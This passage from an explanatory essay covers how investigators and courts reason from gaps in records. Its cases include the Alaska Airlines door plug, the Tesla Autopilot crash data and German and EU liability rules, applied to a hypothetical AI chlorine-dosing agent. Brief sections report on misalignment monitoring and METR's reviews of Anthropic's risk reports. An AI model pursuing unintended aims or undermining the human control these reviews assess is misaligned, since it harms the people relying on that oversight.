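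Alerts have the same limitation. OpenAI's October 2026 account, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, describes monitoring every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of its most capable models, but a lack of alerts provides no evidence about unmonitored activity.

### Holes in the series, and a small hash chain

Sequence numbers are the simplest way to look for a removed entry. If the approval log goes from 4,417 to 4,419, something probably received the number 4,418. It may not have been an approval, because many databases use up a number when an attempt to save an entry fails. Sequence numbers also can't reveal the removal of the newest entries, since that leaves no gap.

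A hash chain makes such removals harder to hide. Suppose each entry contains a single number, and its code is computed by tripling the previous code, adding the new number and keeping the last two digits. The starting code is 0.

| Entry | Content | Code in the original log | Code if entry 2 is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 81 | (no entry) |
| 3 | 30 | 73 | 66 |
| 4 | 8 | 27 | 06 |

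If someone erases entry 2 and changes nothing else, an investigator can detect it. Tripling 12 and adding 30 gives 66, but entry 3 carries the code 73. The person could hide the removal by recalculating the later codes, as in the last column, so that every code is correct.

The last column is also exactly what the log would contain if nobody had ever made entry 2. The chain alone can't distinguish a removed entry, with the later codes recalculated, from an event that was never logged, but an outsider's copy of the latest code can. If the developer received 27 when the logger wrote entry 4, the utility can't produce a log ending in 06 without revealing a change. If the developer received 06, entry 2 was already absent by then. It might have existed briefly before that, so sending copies more often leaves less time for an undetected removal.

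Different entries would often get the same two-digit code by chance. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are so long that there is no publicly known practical way to find two different entries with the same code.

An outsider's copy of the full entries is better than a copy of the codes because it preserves the original content as well as revealing changes. But the copy can be missing the same entries as the original log, as happened with Theodoro's two logs, and the outsider may have its own reasons to keep quiet.

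### Who could have changed the record

Access metadata shows which accounts opened, edited, exported or deleted a file, which can narrow the list of people who could have changed an approval log. It can be nearly useless if people share a password, because it doesn't show which of them used the account. An administrator who can edit the approval log may also be able to edit the access records.

German courts have had to decide how much weight to give an entry as evidence when the software keeps no edit history. In a judgment of April 2021 (VI ZR 84/19), the Federal Court of Justice considered a patient's claim that an eye doctor had failed to examine him properly. IWW reports that the patient and the doctor disagreed about whether she had widened his pupils at the first appointment. Her electronic file contained an entry that she had, but the software let users change entries later without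 marking the change. The court gave the entry no weight as evidence that she had widened his pupils.

According to the insurer HDI (2023), the court distinguished electronic files from paper partly because of the risk of accidental deletion. The patient didn't have to point to signs that anyone had altered the file, which patients usually can't do, according to DocCheck. The burden of proof didn't automatically shift to the doctor, but the entry no longer helped her and she needed other evidence. As a matter of probability, this seems right only if editing without a trace is a realistic risk in the particular practice, but the rule gives doctors a strong reason to buy better software. The medical journal article *Rechtssichere digitale Dokumentation* says many practice systems can already solve the problem.

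Even a sound record is only evidence. The BGH's December 2023 judgment *Geburtsschaden* (VI ZR 108/21) concerned the midwife's note that a junior doctor had seen the heart tracing. It reversed an appeal court that had treated the note as correct unless the doctors disproved it. The judgment explains that a signed private document fully proves only that its author made the statement. The trial judge must decide on all the evidence whether the statement is true. The statute presumes that unrecorded treatment did not happen, but it does not presume that recorded treatment did.

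The judgment also shows how to test a claimed habit. The junior doctor couldn't remember seeing the tracing at 19.10, but said he always initialled a tracing when he looked at one. The appeal court replied that he had certainly looked at it at 19.45 or later, and hadn't initialled it then either. One known failure disproves "always", though it doesn't show how often he forgot. An investigator at the utility could similarly check whether the log contains approvals that other evidence confirms.

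### The missing removal record at Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. Four bolts should have stopped this one from sliding upwards. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concludes that all four were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft.

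Boeing had to open the plug at its factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023 so that a supplier could replace five faulty rivets. Company procedure required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and required a quality inspection. Investigators found no such record in the production system, and Boeing found none in its other records.

The procedure almost certainly required a record of the plug's removal. On the evening before the plug was opened, someone noted in Boeing's tracking system that any removal would need a record first. But the procedure was more than 50 pages long and gave more exceptions than instructions about when to make a record. Regulators and Boeing had linked it to 16 compliance problems from 2018 to 2023, including workers' failures to create required records. An investigator therefore had good reason to doubt that a missing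 record meant the plug had not been opened.

Someone applying the maxim "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done" would have wrongly concluded that nobody opened the plug. They would have been right about two other steps that the same document should have covered, because nobody put the bolts back or inspected the closure. A single missing document can conceal both steps that workers took and steps that they didn't, so investigators need to ask about each step separately.

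The NTSB used evidence from outside the missing record to tell what did not happen from what was not recorded. A tracking message at 7.00 on 18 September reported that a mechanic was opening the door, and another at 11.00 reported that the supplier had access. The NTSB's report puts the earliest evidence of an open plug at 10.53 in one place and 10.35 in another. A team lead on the afternoon shift remembered finding the plug open on a stand and strapping it up. It was still open at 17.09 the next day. At about 18.39, staff texting about the cabin's interior shared a photograph of the plug, now closed. The photograph showed no hardware at three of the four bolt positions, and the fourth was out of view.

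Physical evidence showed what the photograph couldn't. If the plug had torn loose with its bolts in place, they would have caused damage around the four holes, but the NTSB's laboratory found none. Faint outlines of washers around the upper holes showed that hardware had once been there. Together with the factory's records, this evidence supports a sequence in which workers removed the bolts and never replaced them, and does so more convincingly than any log could have.

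Some of the records that did exist were unreliable. On 6 September, a contract mechanic recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. His employer said he had confused the aircraft with another one. Two weeks later, a Boeing inspector signed off related work after checking that the required signatures were there, without looking at the aircraft.

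Investigators never found out who opened or closed the plug. Badge records placed the door manager and four members of his team at the fuselage on the morning of 18 September, but employees generally didn't scan their badges in their usual work area, so investigators couldn't use those records to rule out anyone else. Everyone who gave a statement denied knowing who had opened it. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after that morning. At a media briefing, a Boeing executive said the company knew that the crew who move aircraft had closed the plug. At the NTSB's hearing, she agreed that the interviews didn't identify who had done it.

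The cockpit recording was also lost. The recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time after the landing, so it recorded over the accident flight. The loss was unrelated to the missing bolts, but it prevented the NTSB from fully explaining why the crew had trouble communicating. Because the loss has an ordinary technical explanation, there is no reason to infer that the recording would have embarrassed anyone.

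### Recovered crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Boeing record apparently never existed, but in the lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the company had a copy of the missing data.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system in use. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Data from the car could show how the crash unfolded, but Tesla said it didn't have the data.

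The plaintiffs had recovered a chip from the car and hired a self-described hacker to decode it. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), reports that he found key data marked for deletion in a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's memory. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received a "collision snapshot" within moments of the crash. Tesla later said in court that it had the data on its servers.

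Computers often delete a file by marking its space as available, and the content remains until something overwrites it, which explains how an expert could recover the data years later. Without the chip, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on Tesla's account of its own servers. The confirmation of receipt was probably just as important, since it showed that there was a second copy and who should have it. When a record is missing, investigators should look for evidence that someone sent it as well as the record itself.

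The recovery disproved Tesla's claim that the data was unavailable, but it didn't show why Tesla made it. A careless search could leave the same evidence as deliberate concealment. To tell them apart, an investigator would want to know who at Tesla searched, which servers they searched and what they knew about how cars send crash data.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jury was deciding responsibility for the crash, so its verdict isn't a finding that Tesla hid the data on purpose. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal,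 2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026, several outside groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. The Chamber's brief addresses the size of the punitive award and which safety features the law can require, so the court may decide the case without discussing the missing data.

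### The blank at 2.14

Suppose investigators at the water utility preserved the evidence early and now work through the six questions. The policy requires a logged approval for any large dosing change. Its annex exempts emergency corrections only when chlorine has fallen below the legal minimum. The sensor readings never fell that low, so the exemption does not apply and the blank is a gap.

The logger's signals arrived every minute that night, and the log contains the planted tests from 2.10 and 2.20. The agent's settings required it to request approval for large changes, and its activity log shows a request at 2.13. The approval log should have recorded any click in response, but it did not cover approvals by phone.

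The numbers in the approval log run without a break, and the hash code the developer received at 2.15 matches the current log, so nobody can have removed an earlier entry since then. To remove one before 2.15, someone would have had to act within a minute or so of the approval, before anyone knew the dose was harmful.

The most informative trace is in the pump log, which shows the dose rising at exactly 2.14, sixty seconds after the request. The approval software has a setting that lets a request go ahead if nobody answers within sixty seconds. An operator could have clicked at that second by coincidence, but the setting is a much better explanation. If the software had instead blocked every change until someone clicked, the dose increase would have been evidence that somebody did click or that the block had failed, and the missing record would have looked more like a lost entry.

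The phone company has no record of a call to or from the control room that night. The access records show that nobody edited the approval log in the following week, although two engineers and the developer's administrators had permission to. The developer also provides its server record, which contains the request but no answer.

The investigators can now rule out an exemption and have strong evidence against an outage, a deleted entry and an approval through the software. They still can't tell whether the operator read the request, thought it looked fine and let the timer run out, or was asleep, because the logs would be identical in both cases. A record of whether anyone had touched the control room computer in that minute might help, and so might the operator's account, especially if the investigators hear it before showing the operator the logs.

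A different finding at an early step could have changed the inquiry. If the logger's signals had stopped from 2.05 to 2.40, the investigators would have had to rely on the pump log and the developer's server. If the hash codes had not matched, they would have had a reason to look for an erased entry. If the access records had then shown that a manager's account deleted something two days later, they would still have needed to establish who was using the account and what the entry contained.

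## How far an inference from a gap should reach

Suppose a court accepts the investigators' findings and concludes that nobody approved the change at 2.14. The blank in the log is evidence that the step was not taken, but it doesn't establish that the utility owes the residents anything. To win, they must also show that omitting the step was a fault, that the fault made them ill, and that the utility must pay for it.

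### Where the chain can break

| Conclusion | How it could fail at the water utility |
|---|---|
| Nobody approved the change | The operator approved it by calling across the control room to a colleague |
| Leaving it unapproved was a fault | A screen failure that nobody could have foreseen hid the request |
| The fault caused the illness | A careful operator would have seen the same misleading readings and approved |
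| The utility must pay | The developer switched on the sixty-second setting in an update without telling the utility |

The agent raised the dose in response to sensor readings. If the sensor had drifted and showed chlorine falling steadily, an operator who checked it would have seen the same readings and might well have approved the dose. Human approval isn't a reliable safeguard even when the sensor works, since most people in Anthropic's test didn't refuse a clearly dangerous command.

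The English case *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) shows how a court can treat a defendant who says that the missing step would have made no difference. A hospital doctor failed to come when a nurse reported that a two-year-old boy was struggling to breathe. His heart later stopped, and he suffered brain damage. A breathing tube would have prevented this, but the doctor testified that she would not have inserted one. The House of Lords held that her testimony wasn't enough, because a defendant can't escape liability by saying that she would have committed a second fault, so the court also had to ask whether not inserting the tube would have been negligent. Experts disagreed, the court accepted that a responsible doctor might not have inserted it, and the family lost.

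By the same reasoning, the water utility would need to defend itself by arguing that a competent operator could reasonably have approved this dose on these readings, not by proving that its night operator approves everything.

Small doubts about each link can also add up. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody approved the change, a 60% chance that a competent operator would have refused it, and a 90% chance that chlorine rather than a stomach virus made a particular resident ill. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is:

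90% × 60% × 90% = 48.6%

Each link is more likely than not, but the whole chain isn't. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out this problem in 1977, and legal scholars still disagree about it. Courts usually consider each element of a claim separately, so the resident might win anyway. If an irrebuttable presumption required the court to treat the lack of approval as certain, the probability of the whole chain would rise to 54%. A rule about the log would then have made the chain more likely than not, without any new evidence about the sensor or the illness.

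### When a missing finding counts as abnormal

The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, has limited how far along this chain a patient can argue from a gap in a medical file. Its judgment VI ZR 71/17, *Beweiserleichtung zu Gunsten des Patienten im Arzthaftungsprozess* (2019), concerns a man whose right foot was hurt in an assault in May 2010. A surgeon found a small fracture of the heel bone and fitted a protective boot. A week later the boot was pressing on the foot, so the surgeon replaced it with a plaster cast. The man later developed complex regional pain syndrome, a long-lasting pain disorder.

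The patient said that his foot was painful and swollen when the boot came off, and that the surgeon put on a closed cast. The surgeon said that he saw no swelling and that he cut the cast open, which leaves room for swelling. His file did not record the state of the foot or any cut in the cast.

The appeal court in Karlsruhe resolved both missing notes in the patient's favour, which established almost everything the patient needed for compensation. It presumed that the surgeon had not cut the cast and that the foot had looked as the patient described. It considered the treatment a gross error on those facts, so it also presumed that the treatment had caused the pain syndrome.

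The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the decision. It confirmed the presumption about unrecorded measures but held that the presumption usually goes no further. The presumption doesn't by itself shift the burden of proof on causation or establish that an unrecorded examination had the result the patient claims. A court may infer an abnormal result that called for action only if such a result was sufficiently probable, which German courts generally take to mean more likely than not.

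There was evidence that the foot had not been swollen when the cast was applied. The court's expert said that a closed cast on a swollen foot would have caused massive swelling and raging pain within two or three days, and the surgeon's notes from June, if accurate, ruled that out. The appeal court had refused to rely on the notes because the file was incomplete on a central point. The Bundesgerichtshof held that no rule makes one such gap discredit the rest of a record. It sent the case back for the appeal court to decide how likely it was that the foot had been swollen.

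The judgment distinguishes between inferring that a step was skipped and inferring what it would have shown. Suppose the water utility can't produce a record of the weekly calibration test for its chlorine sensor. A German court applying the same reasoning could presume that nobody carried out the test. It would want other evidence, such as water samples taken by hand that disagreed with the sensor's readings, before inferring that the test would have revealed a faulty sensor.

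### When the defendant has to disprove causation

The same court was much harder on a defendant when other evidence established serious fault. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 92/16* (2017) concerns a seriously ill man in his late seventies who paid €17.90 a month for an emergency call button at home. When he pressed it on 9 April 2012, the call handler heard only groaning for several minutes, and attempts to ring him back failed. The handler sent a security guard with first-aid training instead of an ambulance. The guard called a colleague, and they lifted the man onto his couch and left. Two days later his carers found him paralysed on one side and unable to speak properly. He had had a stroke, probably one to three days before he reached hospital.

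Nobody could establish exactly when the stroke had happened or whether faster treatment would have helped. His daughters, who continued the lawsuit after his death, lost in the lower courts. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the emergency call service had to prove that the damage would have occurred even if it had called an ambulance at once. The court reasoned that if someone grossly neglects a professional or organisational duty that protects life and health, it would be unfair to make the injured person bear the resulting uncertainty. German courts already applied this rule to doctors, and in 1962 the court had applied it to a swimming instructor whose pupil drowned.

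The facts of the call were largely clear, and a recording captured the handler playing down the emergency and laughing while he asked the security firm to attend. The finding of gross neglect therefore did not depend on a gap in the record. In *Sweet*, by contrast, the Alaska court shifted the burden of proof on causation because the hospital had lost its nursing records.

At the water utility, the best evidence of gross neglect would be the software setting that let a large dose go ahead after sixty seconds without an answer, not the blank log. If a German court considered the setting a gross breach of a duty to protect the town's health, the residents would no longer have to prove that a competent operator would have refused the dose. Instead, the utility would have to prove that proper supervision would not have prevented their illness.

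These shifts matter a great deal in Germany because claimants there must normally do more than show that a fact is probable. Katzenmeier (2026), a law professor in Cologne, told a parliamentary committee in March that the judge needs a degree of certainty that silences doubt without completely excluding it. The Greens wanted to let patients prove causation by showing that it was more likely than not. Katzenmeier opposed this because courts can rarely measure such probabilities, and a step from 49.9% to 50.1% would decide the whole case. He also thought it would make doctors liable for creating a risk when nobody had established that they caused harm.

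His warning about false precision applies to the 48.6% above, which comes from three invented figures. But under a rule about gross neglect, the whole burden of proof shifts when a judge calls an error "gross" instead of ordinary, and nobody can measure grossness precisely either.

A compromise would make the utility pay each resident 48.6% of the loss. Katzenmeier rejects this too. He argues that someone the defendant did injure deserves full compensation, and that a defendant who may not have caused the injury has a legitimate interest in paying nothing. Almost every successful claimant would also lose part of the award, because certainty is rare.

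### Disclosure and presumptions in EU product liability law

Product liability law can avoid some of these difficulties because liability doesn't depend on whether anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products and defines products to include software. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a recital confirms that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

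If the water utility were in the EU and the directive applied, the residents could sue the developer of the dosing agent without proving that anyone had skipped an approval. They would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. They would also have to prove that they fell ill and that the defect caused the illness.

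Article 9 helps the residents obtain evidence. If they request it and have presented enough to make their claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges have to take trade secrets into account. They can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, which could be useful if it consists of millions of log lines. The developer can request evidence from the residents if it shows that it needs that evidence for its defence.

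Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the residents but requires the court to presume some facts in their favour.

| If this happens | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | The agent was defective |
| The residents show that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The agent was defective |
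| The residents show that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The agent was defective |
| The residents establish a defect, and their illness is typical of it | The defect caused the illness |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the residents show that a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The developer can rebut every one of these presumptions.

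A developer that withholds a server log therefore faces a presumption that its agent was defective, whatever the log contains. This presumption may be too strong as an inference about the log's contents, since the developer might be protecting a trade secret. It is easier to defend as a way to make developers obey the court, because the developer can avoid it by producing the log, which the judge can keep confidential. The court will also often know that the log exists, so the developer's silence is more informative than that of the utilities that might never have measured their review rates.

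The presumption for difficult cases could change outcomes especially in Germany. The directive's articles don't define "likely", but if it means something close to "more likely than not", German courts will judge defective software by roughly the standard that Katzenmeier opposes for medical treatment. The residents would first have to show excessive difficulty, and an AI system whose reasoning nobody can fully reconstruct is an obvious candidate for that.

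The utility might also be liable under the directive, whose definition of a product covers all movable things, including raw materials. A court could therefore treat tap water as a product. The residents would then need to show only that the water contained a dangerous amount of chlorine and made them ill, so it would hardly matter whether anyone had approved the dose.

### When the new rules begin

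The directive applies to products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, as in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Since the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, neither law would have covered a product launched on that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws that put the directive into effect. If a country is late, its residents normally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

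The water utility's agent was on the market before these dates, so a claim over it would fall under the 1985 directive. That directive has no counterpart to Article 9 or to the presumptions in Article 10, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

### Records that the developer never made

A log that a developer never kept isn't "at the defendant's disposal", so the presumption for failing to disclose doesn't seem to apply. On the ordinary meaning of the words, it wouldn't apply to a log that the developer had already deleted either, though national rules on destroying evidence might. This gives a developer that expects to be sued some of the same incentive to record little that Rule 37(e) creates in the United States.

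The rule on mandatory safety requirements partly closes this loophole. According to one of the directive's recitals, which guide judges but don't bind them, the rule covers products that lack legally required logging functions. For a dosing agent, however, the AI Act's logging duties don't begin until December 2027. And because the recital concerns a product's capabilities, the residents couldn't use this rule against the developer if the developer built a logging function and the utility switched it off.

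The residents might argue instead that the lack of logs makes proof excessively difficult. Article 10 mentions technical or scientific complexity "in particular", so other kinds of difficulty could also count. But the residents would still need other evidence, such as the pump log, to show that a defect was likely. A gap could therefore help them qualify for the presumption, but it wouldn't be enough on its own.

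### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered organisations that use AI as well as those that make it. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI systems.

Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to preserve and disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The court could also have presumed that a defendant's fault led to what the AI system did, if that was reasonably likely. The defendant could have rebutted either presumption. The injured person would still have had to prove that the system's action caused the harm.

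The proposal would have fit the residents' case better than product liability law does, because their complaint is mainly about how the utility supervised its agent. If the utility had ignored an order to hand over its approval log, the court would have presumed fault, but the residents would still have had to connect the high dose to their illness. The presumption would not have applied if the log had never existed, because the proposal, too, covered only evidence that the defendant had.

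The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and that it would consider whether to try another approach. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that a patchwork of 27 national systems would now govern AI liability. National law therefore still governs fault claims against the utility.

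### Treating lost evidence as a harm of its own

The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein proposed a way to compensate people for a missing record without drawing any conclusion about the missing step. In *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001), they argue that a person who wrongfully destroys someone's ability to prove a claim has caused what they call evidential damage. A court can respond by shifting the burden of proof or by making the wrongdoer pay for the evidential damage itself.

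Suppose a resident's illness cost her $20,000. She would have had a 60% chance of winning with a complete approval log, but has a 20% chance without it. One simple way to value the lost log is to multiply the 40-point difference by $20,000, which gives $8,000. The court could award this sum without deciding whether anyone approved the dose.

This approach is appealingly modest because the award compensates the residents for something that certainly happened. Someone lost the log, and that left them worse off in court. The same approach could also apply to a company that had nothing to do with the chlorine, such as a cloud provider that had promised to store the log and lost it.

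But the 60% depends on what the log contained, which nobody knows. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), a child's lawyers accused a hospital of deliberately destroying records of his birth. The California Supreme Court refused to allow a separate lawsuit over the destruction, partly because a jury could only guess what the records would have shown. It also thought that existing penalties were usually adequate and that fear of such lawsuits would make people keep useless records at great expense. The Alaska court in *Sweet* likewise preferred to shift the burden of proof rather than allow a separate claim.

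Katzenmeier's objections to proportional payments also apply here. A resident whose claim would have failed if the log existed receives $8,000, while one whose claim would have succeeded receives much less than her loss. Porat and Stein's proposal also depends on a wrongful act. If no law, contract or other duty required the utility to log approvals, it did nothing wrong by keeping no log, and the residents would have no evidential damage to claim.

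### Logs in another company's hands

If the developer loses its server log, a presumption against the utility punishes a company that couldn't have prevented the loss. If the court presumes nothing against anyone, the missing log disadvantages the residents instead.

US federal courts address part of this problem by requiring a party to a lawsuit to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", which courts generally take to include documents it has a legal right to obtain from someone else. Some courts also include documents it could obtain in practice. If the utility's contract entitled it to the developer's logs, a judge could expect it to request them before the 30-day deletion date. Responsibility for the missing logs would then depend on a contract that the residents had no part in writing.

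The European Union directive links the presumption of a defect to a defendant's failure to disclose evidence at its own disposal. The utility's refusal to release a log that only it held therefore wouldn't trigger the presumption against the developer. But under Article 13, the developer couldn't reduce what it owed the residents by blaming the utility's operator for contributing to the accident. Where several manufacturers or suppliers are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the residents recover the full amount from any of them and leaves the companies to divide it among themselves.

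It is harder to hold a cloud provider liable. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so a provider whose outage caused a dangerous dose might be liable. A provider that only lost the log afterwards wouldn't be, because the loss didn't make anyone ill. A claim for evidential damage might cover that loss if the provider owed a duty to the residents as well as to its customer.

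Even complete logs may not show which company's step caused the harm. Mahale compared two ways of finding the responsible step in 60 simulated runs of the simple four-step model, in which an agent retrieves information and then acts on it. A method that looks for the point where the outcome became inevitable always picked the final action. A method that looks for the step whose own choice made the most difference picked the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible and wants companies to state which question they are answering.

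At the water utility, one company might have supplied the sensor reading and another the agent that sent the pump command. The choice of method could then determine which company appears responsible. A court should require each company's expert to explain that choice.

### When auditors and investigators can leave the question open

Auditors and safety investigators, unlike courts, can report that they don't know whether anyone approved the dose.

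Financial auditors have detailed rules for this in International Standard on Auditing 705. When an auditor can't obtain enough evidence and the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated problem. If the possible errors are material and pervasive, the auditor declines to give an opinion, which is called a disclaimer. An adverse opinion, which says that the accounts are wrong, requires evidence of material and pervasive errors, so an auditor can't base one on missing records alone.

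The same distinction applies to the 1,000 agent actions whose records showed that between 88% and 98% had proper review. If a regulator requires 85%, the company passes even if every unrecorded review was improper. If it requires 99%, the company fails even if all of them were proper. If it requires 95%, the auditor can't tell whether the company passed, and should report that instead of treating the 100 blanks as failures.

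Safety investigators can also leave a cause undetermined. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Searchers never found its flight recorders, and in 2018 Malaysia's investigators reported that they could not determine why the aircraft disappeared. Compensation doesn't always require knowing the cause. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is liable for a passenger's death in an accident up to a set amount, even without proof of fault. It is also liable above that amount unless it shows that it was not negligent. A legislature could similarly make the operators of dangerous AI systems pay without requiring a court to infer anything from a gap in the record.

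If investigators can leave a question open, a company with something to hide has a reason to give them less evidence, since it may prefer "undetermined" to a damaging finding. Financial auditors have some protection against this. If managers refuse access, the auditor must ask them to reconsider, and may have to resign if they still refuse and the possible errors are pervasive. A disclaimer of opinion is also bad for a listed company, because its lenders and shareholders will want to know the reason.

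Reviewers of AI companies are beginning to face the same choices. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They relied only on the company's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

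This is similar to a qualified opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues did not treat the missing assurance as proof of danger, nor did they substitute their best guess for evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers state that it made no redactions.

Another case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. Outsiders can't verify that explanation, but it is plausible, so the redactions are weak evidence that the material was unfavourable.

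METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know much more about this gap than the residents do about the blank in the approval log, because someone outside the company saw the missing material and could describe its importance.

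An AI reviewer who gives a qualified opinion lacks the standards that a financial auditor has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could verify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Without such standards, "insufficient evidence" can mean almost anything, so the reviewer has to specify which records were missing and which of them could have changed the result.
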